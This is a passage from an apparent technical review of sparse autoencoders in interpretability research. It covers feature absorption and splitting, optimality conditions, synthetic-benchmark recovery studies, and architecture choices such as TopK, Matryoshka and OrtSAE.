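Independent features pass at every cosine if neither is active more than half the time, because the range then covers −1 to 1. If latent 2 is active on 80% of inputs, the upper end of the range falls to 0.25, which rules out cosines below −0.25. Independent features with positive cosines always pass.

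Correlation alone doesn't violate this condition either. Two features that nearly always occur together still satisfy it if each occasionally takes on its full range of values while the other is absent.

If two features are never off together, the range loses its lower end, and the training objective does not preserve closely aligned directions. For example, suppose latent 2 averages 1 and never drops below 0.4 while latent 1 is off. The cosine between their directions can then be at most 0.6 for the objective to preserve them.

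The condition is even harder to meet when features are binary. Take two perpendicular features, each present on 75% of inputs, with at least one always present. The condition requires a cosine of −1/3, so perpendicular latents for the two features are unstable. Another dictionary puts both features into the bias and uses each latent to subtract one feature when it is absent. This lowers the average L1 from 1.5 to 0.5, but the latents then detect the absence of the features a researcher would want to name.

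Mutually exclusive categories pass in pairs, but a dictionary with many latents has to meet a joint version of the condition. For each latent, the list of its cosines with all the others, with signs reversed, must be a weighted average of the lists of rescaled values on inputs where that latent is silent. For categories with shares $q_j$ that are sometimes all absent, Dorrell shows that this reduces to

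$$\sum_{j \ne k} q_j\,(1 - \cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1$$

for every category $k$. Perpendicular directions always satisfy this, because the shares add up to less than 1. Even completely opposed directions satisfy it if the other categories together cover no more than half the inputs.

If one category is always present, the sum must equal 1. The latents for five equally common colours must then have pairwise cosines of −1/4, even if the network stores the colours at right angles. The bias represents the average of the five colours, and each latent adds only the difference between its colour and that average. Each category still has its own latent, but the directions change.

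### Why nested features fail

The labrador latent is always zero when the dog latent is zero. The range is the single point −1, so the cosine would have to be 1, meaning the two latents would point the same way. At any other cosine, a small step towards absorption lowers the loss, because $M$ is zero and the dog latent needs no added constant. The condition with the two latents swapped does not cause this problem, because other dogs appear when the labrador latent is zero.

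Absorption restores stability by making the latents mutually exclusive. In the earlier example, labradors and other dogs each appear on 25% of inputs. After absorption, the stable range is −1 to 3 in both directions, and the cosine between the two latents is 0.71, well within that range. Splitting also restores stability, because latents for individual breeds are mutually exclusive.

Plascencia cites a separate proof that, for two nested features and exact codes, the best dictionary has one direction along the parent and one along the sum of parent and child, which is again absorption.

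Partial absorption can satisfy the condition. Once the dog latent stops firing on the weakest labradors, the labrador latent sometimes fires without it, which opens up the range. This is consistent with the toy run in which a parent latent stopped firing when the parent feature was weak but still fired faintly when it was strong.

A single input with a labrador and no dog could also be enough for the original pair to pass the condition. Yet *A is for Absorption* found partial absorption when 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent. The two results are compatible because the condition can rule a pair out but can't guarantee that training will find a pair that passes. Dorrell also notes that correlated features mix slightly in the best dictionary unless the L1 penalty is vanishingly small.

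### Features that the dictionary leaves out

A similar condition restricts what an optimal dictionary can leave in its reconstruction error. Suppose the error contains a pattern along a unit direction $u$, with centred strength $s$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the L1 penalty have weight $2\lambda$. For a latent with decoder direction $w$, $-w \cdot u$ must lie within the range of $\lambda s/\sigma^2$ over inputs where the latent is inactive. Otherwise, a change in when the latent fires would reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

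An independent feature can stay in the error. If it has strength 1 on 20% of inputs and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.1, its cosine with the latent can be anything from −0.5 to 0.125, including zero. A stronger penalty widens this interval.

A nested feature is harder to leave out without distorting another latent. Suppose the dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent, and labradors appear on 25% of inputs. When the dog latent is inactive, the missing labrador feature has only one possible value, absent, so the condition requires a cosine of exactly 0.13. A perpendicular labrador direction therefore can't remain entirely in the error, and some of it has to go into the dog latent. This is the same hedging that occurred in single-latent autoencoders with nested features.

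Looser hierarchies cause trouble only when the features point in certain directions. Dorrell imagines a "yellow" feature that is strong in daytime and weak otherwise. A dictionary with a daytime latent can leave "yellow" in the reconstruction error unless the two directions oppose each other.

### The limit of a very wide dictionary

With enough latents, the loss favours a dictionary in which no input needs more than one latent. If an activation uses two latents with different directions, their values add up to more than the length of their combined contribution. Replacing them with one latent that points along that contribution gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty. *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008) proves this for a related problem, in which an optimal dictionary of unlimited size copies data points. The paper calls such solutions trivial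 and adds a second penalty to avoid them.

Dorrell refines the result by counting rays, half-lines that start at the bias. Activations on the same ray can share a latent, since only their distance from the bias differs. Activations within $\lambda$ of the bias need no latent. As the penalty shrinks, the best bias approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The narrowest dictionary that reaches the global optimum then has one latent for each ray needed to cover the data.

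In the dog example, half the activations are zero, which is also the geometric median. The rest lie on two rays, one along $d$ and one along $d + l$. The absorbing dictionary is therefore the global optimum. Its L1 is 0.60, and no exact dictionary of any size has a lower L1.

Independent features are also unstable in this limit, although they are stable in a dictionary of the right size. Two perpendicular binary features, each active on 10% of inputs, produce three rays, which are one for each feature and one for their sum. Adding a third latent for the sum lowers the average L1 from 0.200 to 0.194. If the feature strengths vary, every ratio between them gives a new ray, and the optimal number of latents grows with the sample size. Till expected this outcome for wide dictionaries, and here it follows from the loss alone.

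A feature can also get two latents when no other feature is involved. If the activations vary along a single line, the optimum has one latent when at least half the inputs share the lowest value. Otherwise it has two latents with opposite directions, one for each side of the median. Dorrell connects this to an earlier finding that Gemma 2 autoencoders have opposed pairs of latents, each active on 10% to 50% of inputs, and that these pairs disappear when latents can be negative.

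According to the abstract in the ICML 2026 listing for *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, splitting can stop, but according to the paper itself, it continues indefinitely. Both can be true if the outcome depends on the number of rays. Splitting stops once every ray has a latent, but in real activations almost every data point may lie on its own ray.

If no activation has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda$, adding another latent cannot help, and a local optimum is global. Any input with two active latents that point in different directions does not meet this condition, because the L1 penalty leaves an error of $\lambda$ along each direction, which makes the total error longer than $\lambda$.

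A larger dictionary is therefore not necessarily closer to the true features. Its lower loss can come from latents for particular combinations of features, particular ratios between them and, at large enough widths, particular inputs. But increasing the width doesn't always make a dictionary worse. A dictionary with fewer latents than features may need to grow before it can represent them separately, and real dictionaries have far fewer than one latent per activation.

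Codes with only one nonzero entry can still reconstruct activations fairly well. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes a weekend experiment that replaced each activation with the nearest of a set of cluster centres. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as standard sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. StefanHex did not take the result as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders.

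### Tests on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell checked the conditions on a public L1 autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In a sample of about 65,000 tokens from this text, some 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, which was often enough to test. None of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, and again none violated it.

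The same autoencoder did produce violations on data unlike its training data. It gave 146 violating pairs when applied to layer 4, 22 on layer 6, none on layers 7 and 9, and 3 on layer 10. It gave none on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

One parent latent that violates the condition responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it fires so often that a latent for words like "as" and "like" never fires without it. In English, the two rarely fire together. The nesting therefore came from using the autoencoder on the wrong data, and checking the condition could help detect this with little compute.

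The absence of violations among 14 million pairs of latents on OpenWebText is weaker evidence than that number might suggest, because most pairs are unrelated and would pass under almost any theory. A related pair can also pass because the child fires without the parent on a single token. The result fits the claim that training removes strict nesting, but it doesn't show that the network had nested features in the first place. The joint condition also held on OpenWebText in sets of up to 100 latents, though Dorrell searched only around the 25 latents closest to failing.

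The reconstruction error allows a more exact check, because at an optimum the error along an active latent's direction should equal $\lambda$. The training settings imply a median $\lambda$ of 2.32, and the median error along these directions was 2.38. The error condition also held on OpenWebText and on French and German Wikipedia. On code, 4 latents exceeded the limit by 1% to 5%, and in a version with 768 latents, 18 exceeded it by up to 90%. Most of these activations were on whitespace, which code uses much more systematically than prose.

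### What the conditions leave open

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can pass them and still be far from the best one. For example, if two independent, perpendicular features are each present on 80% of inputs, ordinary latents for them pass the pairwise condition. But putting a feature into the bias and subtracting it when it is absent reduces its average L1 penalty from 0.8 to 0.2. There may be no sequence of small improving changes that leads from one arrangement to the other.

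The analysis also assumes that every activation gets its best possible code, but O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder often can't compute that code. The encoder can also influence the dictionary. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found that in vision models, the cosines between decoder directions in standard autoencoders were sharply concentrated around zero. An encoder that picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, produced dictionaries with much more overlap. Some of the orthogonality in a standard dictionary may therefore come from the encoder rather than the loss or the network. Plascencia's trained autoencoders also differed from the two-feature optimum for exact codes, but it is unclear whether the encoder, the larger number of features, the finite sample or the course of training caused the difference.

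### Optimal for the loss, correct for the network

If the loss breaks up strict hierarchies whether or not the network uses them, their absence from a dictionary is not evidence about whether the network uses them. The loss depends only on the activations, so the optimal dictionary is the same whether later layers use the dog direction for every breed or respond only to particular breeds.

"Optimal" also depends on the penalty. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare two dictionaries under an L0 penalty, on data where several children of one parent can be active together. Each child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. With $k$ children active, one latent per child reconstructs the activation exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper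 when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 with two active children and 1.33 with four. Zhang and colleagues call the parent-only outcome absorption, although here the parent absorbs the children, the reverse of what happens to the dog latent. For the same activations, the training objective favours child latents if the researcher sets $\lambda$ below the threshold and a parent latent if they set it above.

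In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues similarly argue that the assumptions built into an autoencoder's architecture limit which concepts it can detect. When features are nested, minimising the standard loss more accurately moves the autoencoder further from a dog latent that fires on every dog, so anyone who wants such a latent has to build that requirement into the method.

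## Do reconstruction and sparsity identify the right features?

Dorrell's conditions describe the best dictionary that the loss allows. In practice, researchers train many autoencoders, plot explained variance against L0, and prefer those that explain the most variance at a given L0. This is sensible if better reconstruction at the same sparsity means the latents are closer to the network's features. Testing that requires knowing the features, so researchers use artificial activations.

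Four studies do this with different data. *Sparse but Wrong* uses features that are perpendicular but correlated. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses independent features crowded into few dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines crowding with nesting and correlation. Plascencia varies how many features are nested in a crowded space.

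| Study | Features | Dimensions | Average number active | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Wrong*, larger test | 50 | 100 | 11 | 50 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 |
| Plascencia, main runs | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 256 or 512 |

### Scoring recovery

The simplest score for each true feature is its highest cosine similarity with any latent's decoder direction. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features then counts as a 0.71 match for both. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this double counting by pairing latents with features one to one. It uses the pairing with the highest total absolute cosine similarity and averages that similarity over the pairs.

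Neither score depends on when a latent fires, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction and compute the latent's F1.

A latent can score well on direction and poorly on firing, or the reverse. In the earlier example of absorption, the dog latent has exactly the right direction but misses the half of the dogs that are labradors, so its F1 is 0.67. The labrador latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its cosine with the labrador direction is only 0.71. The average for the pair, the MCC, is still 0.85, so a fairly high MCC doesn't rule out complete absorption.

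### When L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* starts with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. Training moved the autoencoder away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained part of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents gained a negative part of it instead, and when there were no correlations, the latents did not mix features.

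This is a kind of hedging, but it happens because too few latents can fire on each input, not because the autoencoder has too few latents. Suppose latent $i$ fires on an input where feature $j$ is also active, but latent $j$ is left out by the limit on active latents. If the features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, tilting latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by $\varepsilon$, lowers the squared error on that input by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. On other inputs, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt lowers the average error. *Sparse but Wrong* uses this to prove that the true dictionary is not even a local optimum if some inputs have more active features than the number of latents allowed to fire.

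The proof covers tied autoencoders without a bias. Its formula implies that even negatively correlated features should mix positively if they sometimes occur together. The trained autoencoders behaved differently, probably because their bias already supplied each feature's average contribution. With such a bias, including another feature in a latent helps only if that feature is more common than usual when the latent fires.

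The paper gives an example with two perpendicular features of strength 1, where only one latent can fire at a time. The first feature is active alone on 40% of inputs, and both are active on another 40%. With the true directions, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both are active, for an average squared error of 0.4. Changing the first latent's direction to $(0.83, 0.55)$ reduces the error to 0.154. But the example keeps the second latent fixed on the second feature. If both latents can move, the first can point along the first feature and the second along the sum of the two, which reduces the error to zero. This is another case of absorption, because the second feature never appears without the first.

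In the larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the researchers trained an autoencoder with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one built from the true features and limited to the same L0. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the one built from the true features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoder explained more than twice as much variance, although its latents hardly resembled the true features. Anyone using the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity to choose between the two would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

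The comparison requires the true dictionary to represent eleven active features with five active latents, which is impossible. At an L0 of 11, the trained autoencoder learned the true features. The plot is therefore misleading when L0 is below the true value, but nobody knows the true value for a language model.

### When L0 is too high

When L0 is above the true value, sparsity no longer rules out wrong dictionaries. Suppose two perpendicular features are never active together, but the autoencoder can use two latents on every input. The directions $(0.98, -0.2)$ and $(-0.2, 0.98)$ then reconstruct everything exactly with non-negative values, as does any other pair whose non-negative combinations include both features. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, so its loss doesn't favor the true pair. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out the other pairs either, because it covers only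 dictionaries whose codes are as sparse as the true ones.

In the larger test, an L0 of 18 left many latents correct but mixed features in others, while an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. By contrast, the L0 of JumpReLU autoencoders settled near the true value over a wide range of penalty weights, without the researchers setting it.

*Sparse but Wrong* looks for the right L0 in a real model by measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. When many latents absorb parts of the same features, their directions become more alike, so this average should be lowest when there is little mixing. In the toy data, it was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the latents also did best on more than 100 classification tasks at around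 that L0. Most of the public autoencoders they checked have an L0 below 100.

This measure depends on the true features being nearly orthogonal. If the directions for related features overlap, as they did for the months of the year in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, the dictionary with the lowest average cosine could be wrong. In a test of the measure with 50 features in 40 dimensions, the minimum was still roughly at the true L0, but those overlaps were small and unrelated to which features occurred together. The researchers who tested it recommend it mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong.

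A single correct L0 may not exist. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that L0, the latents were not clean. In Gemma, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that 750 was too low for some and too high for others. *A is for Absorption* also found that the best L0 for detecting first letters in the same model differed from letter to letter.

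### When L0 is right

An incorrect L0 can't explain the results of Korznikov and colleagues, who used the true L0 of 20 and one latent per feature. Their 3,200 features were random directions in 100 dimensions, and each was active independently of the others. In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, because latents in real autoencoders vary widely in how often they fire.

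When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Recovery is difficult here because $K\log(N/K)$ is about 102 and there are only 100 dimensions, but TopK's success shows that the activations contain enough information to find the feature directions.

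When feature frequencies varied, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. A researcher who saw only explained variance and L0 would have no reason to prefer TopK.

In these percentages, a feature that appears on one input in 300,000 counts as much as one that appears on one input in 16. The autoencoders mostly recovered the common features. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If the features TopK recovered were that 43%, it missed only about 1% of occurrences. Missing the rare features would then add little reconstruction error, but it would be a serious problem for someone looking for a rare behaviour. The small share of missed occurrences also suggests that most of TopK's remaining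 reconstruction error came from its codes and not from missing directions.

### Random directions in real models

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether other common tests could distinguish learned latents from random ones in real models. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared each with three restricted versions. One kept random decoder directions throughout training, another kept random encoder directions, and the third kept every decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

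The table gives results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" measures how accurately a single latent detects a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing would score 0.50. "Editing" tests whether changing latents can change one fact the model gives without changing others, such as making it say that Paris is in Japan without changing the language it says people speak in Paris.

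| Version, from Korznikov and colleagues | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The latents whose decoder directions stayed close to their random start were also nearly as easy to explain as those in the fully trained version. A language model that read descriptions of them predicted where they fired with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained version.

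The researchers conclude that these tests can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They overstate the result when they say the restricted versions match full training, because no single version matches it in every column. Across all models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real.

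The third version also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular part of length 0.6, and training can determine all of that part, across Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers required a cosine of 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68. With completely random decoder directions, it was about 0.55. Learned directions therefore seem to help with editing.

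The version with a random decoder scores well on probing because its encoder is still trained, and probing uses only the latents' values, which the encoder computes. Probing therefore can't show whether a decoder direction is correct. Some of the 73,728 latents will also match a given concept by luck, which helps explain why even random encoder directions score 0.64.

### Adding nesting and correlation

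Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also wrote *Sparse but Wrong*, designed their benchmark to include most of the overlaps found in language. Its 16,384 feature directions start out random, and a short procedure then pushes them apart. The cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. They also added weak random correlations and made the features' frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%.

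They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, arguing that the same is true of dictionaries for language models. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activation from the first part of the dictionary alone, had the best MCC and an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both MCC and F1. For every architecture, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

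For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes had an average F1 of 0.974. This score is not strictly comparable with the autoencoders' score, because the autoencoders' latents could match other features and the probes used labels to choose their directions and thresholds. But a latent's encoder also applies a threshold to a linear reading, so the probes show that a single encoder layer can detect these features well. This doesn't conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' proof, which concerns recovering the features' exact strengths.

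Reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces more overlap between features, raised matching pursuit's explained variance but lowered its MCC and F1. Overlapping directions give a flexible encoder more ways to approximate what the previous latents left over, including by using latents for features that are absent. But in a smaller test, O'Neill and colleagues found that better inference also improved the dictionary. Their test had independent features and one latent for each, so a better encoder may help only when the dictionary has room for all the features.

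Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark, and reconstruction looks more useful there than they suggest. At an L0 of 20, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the average cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.64. The corresponding figures were 84% and 0.44 for JumpReLU, 80% and 0.32 for BatchTopK, and 77% and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The order is the same on both measures, so reconstruction can rank autoencoders correctly in some comparisons, even though a high value doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features.

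Matryoshka came last in this test and first in the original one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that many of its latents stop firing at low L0, and had changed its training to reduce the problem, so training may matter here as much as architecture. Recovery improved for all four architectures when Korznikov and colleagues raised L0 to 100, about three times the true value. This conflicts with the idea that the best latents appear at the true L0. However, their score doesn't require each feature to have its own latent, so it may miss some mixing.

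### Neither recovery nor merging

None of Plascencia's 200 main runs recovered all 256 features, and none merged two features. Full recovery was a strict test because each feature needed its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, but individual matches were also rare, with only 215 out of a possible 51,200. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents helped more than any other change, but raised the share of matched features only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

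The near-perfect reconstruction in these runs is weak evidence that good reconstruction can accompany poor recovery. Codes averaged between about 75 and 123 active latents, although some of these may hardly have contributed, because the count includes values as small as $10^{-8}$. The activations have only 64 dimensions, and almost any 64 directions can reconstruct them if the code can use all of them. The number of active latents was also a clear warning sign, since the true number was between 4 and 8. Korznikov and colleagues give better evidence, because their autoencoders failed at the correct L0.

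The 200 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover 10 of the 165 planned settings and all use the same random set of true directions. The 3,300 additional runs cover every setting but use the same directions. One-third of these additional runs had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features.

Nesting made little difference to recovery in this study, which is surprising given how easily it causes absorption elsewhere. But a nested child was active on one input in 1,024 instead of one in 32, so the study can't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of making features rarer. The autoencoders may also have learned too little about individual features for absorption to be visible.

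### Description length

Another way to choose between dictionaries is to compare their description lengths, the number of bits needed to send the activations, including the dictionary, the codes and corrections for any reconstruction error. In 2024, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed using description length to choose an autoencoder's width and L0.

Description length can reverse the ranking given by L0 and L1. In the earlier example with five equally common colours and three equally common shapes, L0 and L1 are lower with one latent for each pair. But naming one of the 15 pairs takes 3.9 bits, the same as naming a colour and then a shape. The total description is therefore shorter with separate latents for colours and shapes, because that dictionary has eight directions instead of 15. The difference is small, though, because the dictionary is sent only once. If some colours tended to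 come with particular shapes, a code for pairs could be shorter on average, and over enough inputs the saving could exceed the bits needed to send the extra directions.

For nested features, the answer depends on how the sender encodes the latents. Suppose again that a quarter of inputs contain a labrador, a quarter contain another dog and half contain no dog. If the sender encodes each latent separately, the version in which both latents fire takes 1.81 bits per input, and absorption takes 1.62. If the sender encodes the labrador latent only when the dog latent is active, the version in which both fire takes 1.5 bits, the minimum for these three cases. This removes absorption's advantage, but it requires the sender to know in advance that labradors are dogs.

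Description length is also hard to use in practice. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that the 2024 method cannot choose L0 for a given width, because it needs all the autoencoders it compares to reconstruct nearly equally well. Bricken and colleagues had already tried a similar criterion and found it unsatisfactory.

### Do synthetic data assume the answer?

All four studies are open to the objection that networks may have no true list of features. The researchers chose a list of directions, generated activations from it, and gave autoencoders lower scores for finding anything else. A real network might instead use curved or multidimensional structures, or have several equally good descriptions.

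Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a minimum requirement. Sparse autoencoders are designed for activations that are sparse sums of fixed directions. If one fails on such activations, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a language model. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces patterns known from real models, such as that Matryoshka autoencoders learn good latents but reconstruct poorly.

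This reply works only if real activations are harder in every relevant way, and they might not be. A network can learn to arrange its features so that the ones it needs to distinguish are easy to separate, whereas the benchmark arranges them almost at random. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how much nesting would be realistic. Success on synthetic data also doesn't transfer reliably. TopK recovered features almost perfectly in the equal-frequency test, but on Gemma-2-2B it was no better than the other architectures at outperforming the partly random versions.

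The objection is strongest for nested features. About two-thirds of the features in the benchmark are children in a tree, and the activations don't fully determine a child's direction. The MCC compares the autoencoder's directions only with those the researchers used, so an autoencoder may score low partly because it learned a different but equally accurate description.

The objection is much weaker against the equal-frequency test of Korznikov and colleagues. Its features are independent, so none implies another, and TopK found nearly all of them from the activations alone. The three architectures that failed found worse descriptions than TopK did, because their codes were just as sparse but left about a third of the variance unexplained.

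## What target does each architecture assume?

When several dictionaries describe the same activations equally well, the autoencoder's design affects which one training finds. Most designs proposed to counter absorption and mixing therefore assume something about how features relate. If that assumption is wrong for a given network, the design can replace one distortion with another.

### What an encoder can separate

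Even the choice between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK involves an assumption of this kind. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the set of activations on which a latent fires. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the latent can single out a category only if such a boundary separates that category from all the others. TopK keeps only the most active latents, and which ones it keeps depends mostly on the direction of the activation, so categories have to differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents on every input, which suits categories that all vary in the same number of dimensions.

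Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters in a plane, some near the origin and some farther out. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had latents that detected an outer cluster perfectly, but their F1 on an inner cluster never exceeded 0.5. TopK did rather poorly on both. A second test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other encoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

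Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, an encoder without these limits. It measures how far the activation is from a set of learned points and turns the distances into latent values that always add up to 1. A SpaDE latent can respond to a compact region, and SpaDE detected both the inner and the outer cluster perfectly. But the study covered only categories that exclude one another. If "red" and "circle" can each get stronger independently, a code whose values must add up to 1 can't raise both values at once.

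*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as a choice between treating concepts as directions and as points. The circle of months would fit either description, since a few directions can span its plane and a set of points can mark positions around it.

### Tied weights

In the toy experiments of *A is for Absorption*, the dog latent didn't fire on labradors because its encoder direction was roughly $d - l$ while its decoder direction was $d$. A tied autoencoder can't do this, since it uses the same direction to encode and decode each latent. *Broken Latents* also found that tying the weights stopped a toy autoencoder from learning a combination of independent features.

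Tied weights don't remove every incentive to mix, though. For example, two perpendicular latents could lie along $d - l$ and $d + l$. A labrador then activates only the second, at 1.41, and any other dog activates both at 0.71. Reconstruction is exact, and L1 is 1.41 for every dog. With the correct latents, L1 is 2 for a labrador and 1 for any other dog. The mixed pair therefore has the lower average L1 if labradors make up more than about 41% of dogs, and the correct pair does if they are rarer. Even above 41%, training may not reach the mixed pair, because rotating the correct latents slightly towards it raises L1.

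Tied weights also assume that features are close to perpendicular, because a tied latent can't tilt its encoder direction away from an overlapping feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes the difference between encoder and decoder weights to this tilting.

The encoder and decoder weights can also be linked more loosely. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the trained encoder converged to the decoder directions transformed by a change of inner product based on the matrix $(DD^\top)^{-1}$. For the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, multiplying by this matrix gives $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, the encoder directions that separate the two features exactly. With more latents than dimensions, the formula can reduce the interference between features but not eliminate it.

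### Penalising similar directions

Another approach leaves the encoder alone and adds a penalty for decoder directions that resemble each other. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, a paper that precedes their comparison with partly random autoencoders, add

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\cos(w_i, w_j)\Big)^2$$

to the usual loss, where $n$ is the number of latents. Each latent pays only for its nearest neighbour. To save computation, the method splits the latents into random groups of about 8,192 at each training step and compares them only within a group.

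A labrador latent that has absorbed "dog" has a cosine of 0.71 with the dog latent, if the features are perpendicular and equally strong. A latent for "red square" has the same cosine with "red" and with "square". The penalty increases the loss in both cases.

The table shows results from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. "Nearest cosine" is the average cosine between a latent and its closest neighbour. "Composition" is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a second, smaller autoencoder can explain using four latents per direction. "Bias removal" measures how well deleting latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession.

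| Autoencoder | Absorption | Explained variance | Bias removal | Nearest cosine | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.322 | 0.112 | 0.340 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.385 | 0.148 | 0.349 |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.308 | 0.354 | 0.490 |
| ReLU | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.144 | 0.549 | 0.527 |

OrtSAE more than halved absorption relative to BatchTopK, with little loss of reconstruction quality. Results on Llama-3-8B were similar, with absorption falling from 0.148 to 0.070. The lower composition score is weaker evidence, because a small autoencoder will have trouble reconstructing directions that a penalty has forced apart, whether or not they represent separate features.

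According to the abstract in the ICLR 2026 listing for *OrtSAE*, the method discovers 9% more distinct features. Korznikov and colleagues compared dictionaries with each other and found that 9% of OrtSAE latents had no BatchTopK latent with a cosine of 0.2 or more, against 1.5% in the BatchTopK comparison. These latents point in new directions, but the comparison doesn't show whether the network uses them.

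The penalty does harm when features really overlap. If "dog" is $(1, 0)$ and "labrador" is $(0.6, 0.8)$, a dictionary with these correct directions is penalized. Replacing the "labrador" direction with one perpendicular to "dog" avoids the penalty and reconstructs every dog just as well. The penalty would also favor replacing the overlapping month directions in the networks of Prieto and colleagues.

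*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a narrower penalty that applies to a latent only if a few other directions can rebuild its direction. It penalizes "red square", which is the sum of "red" and "square", more than two features that merely overlap. The months are also a problem for this penalty. If their directions lay 30 degrees apart on a perfect circle, the sum of December and February would point exactly at January. January would then look like a combination of the two, although we don't think of it as one.

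Researchers can also choose a penalty on overlap to suit how they plan to use the autoencoder. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared inner products of all pairs of decoder directions, aiming to let users change one feature without affecting others. Almost perpendicular directions are useful for that purpose even if the network's own features overlap.

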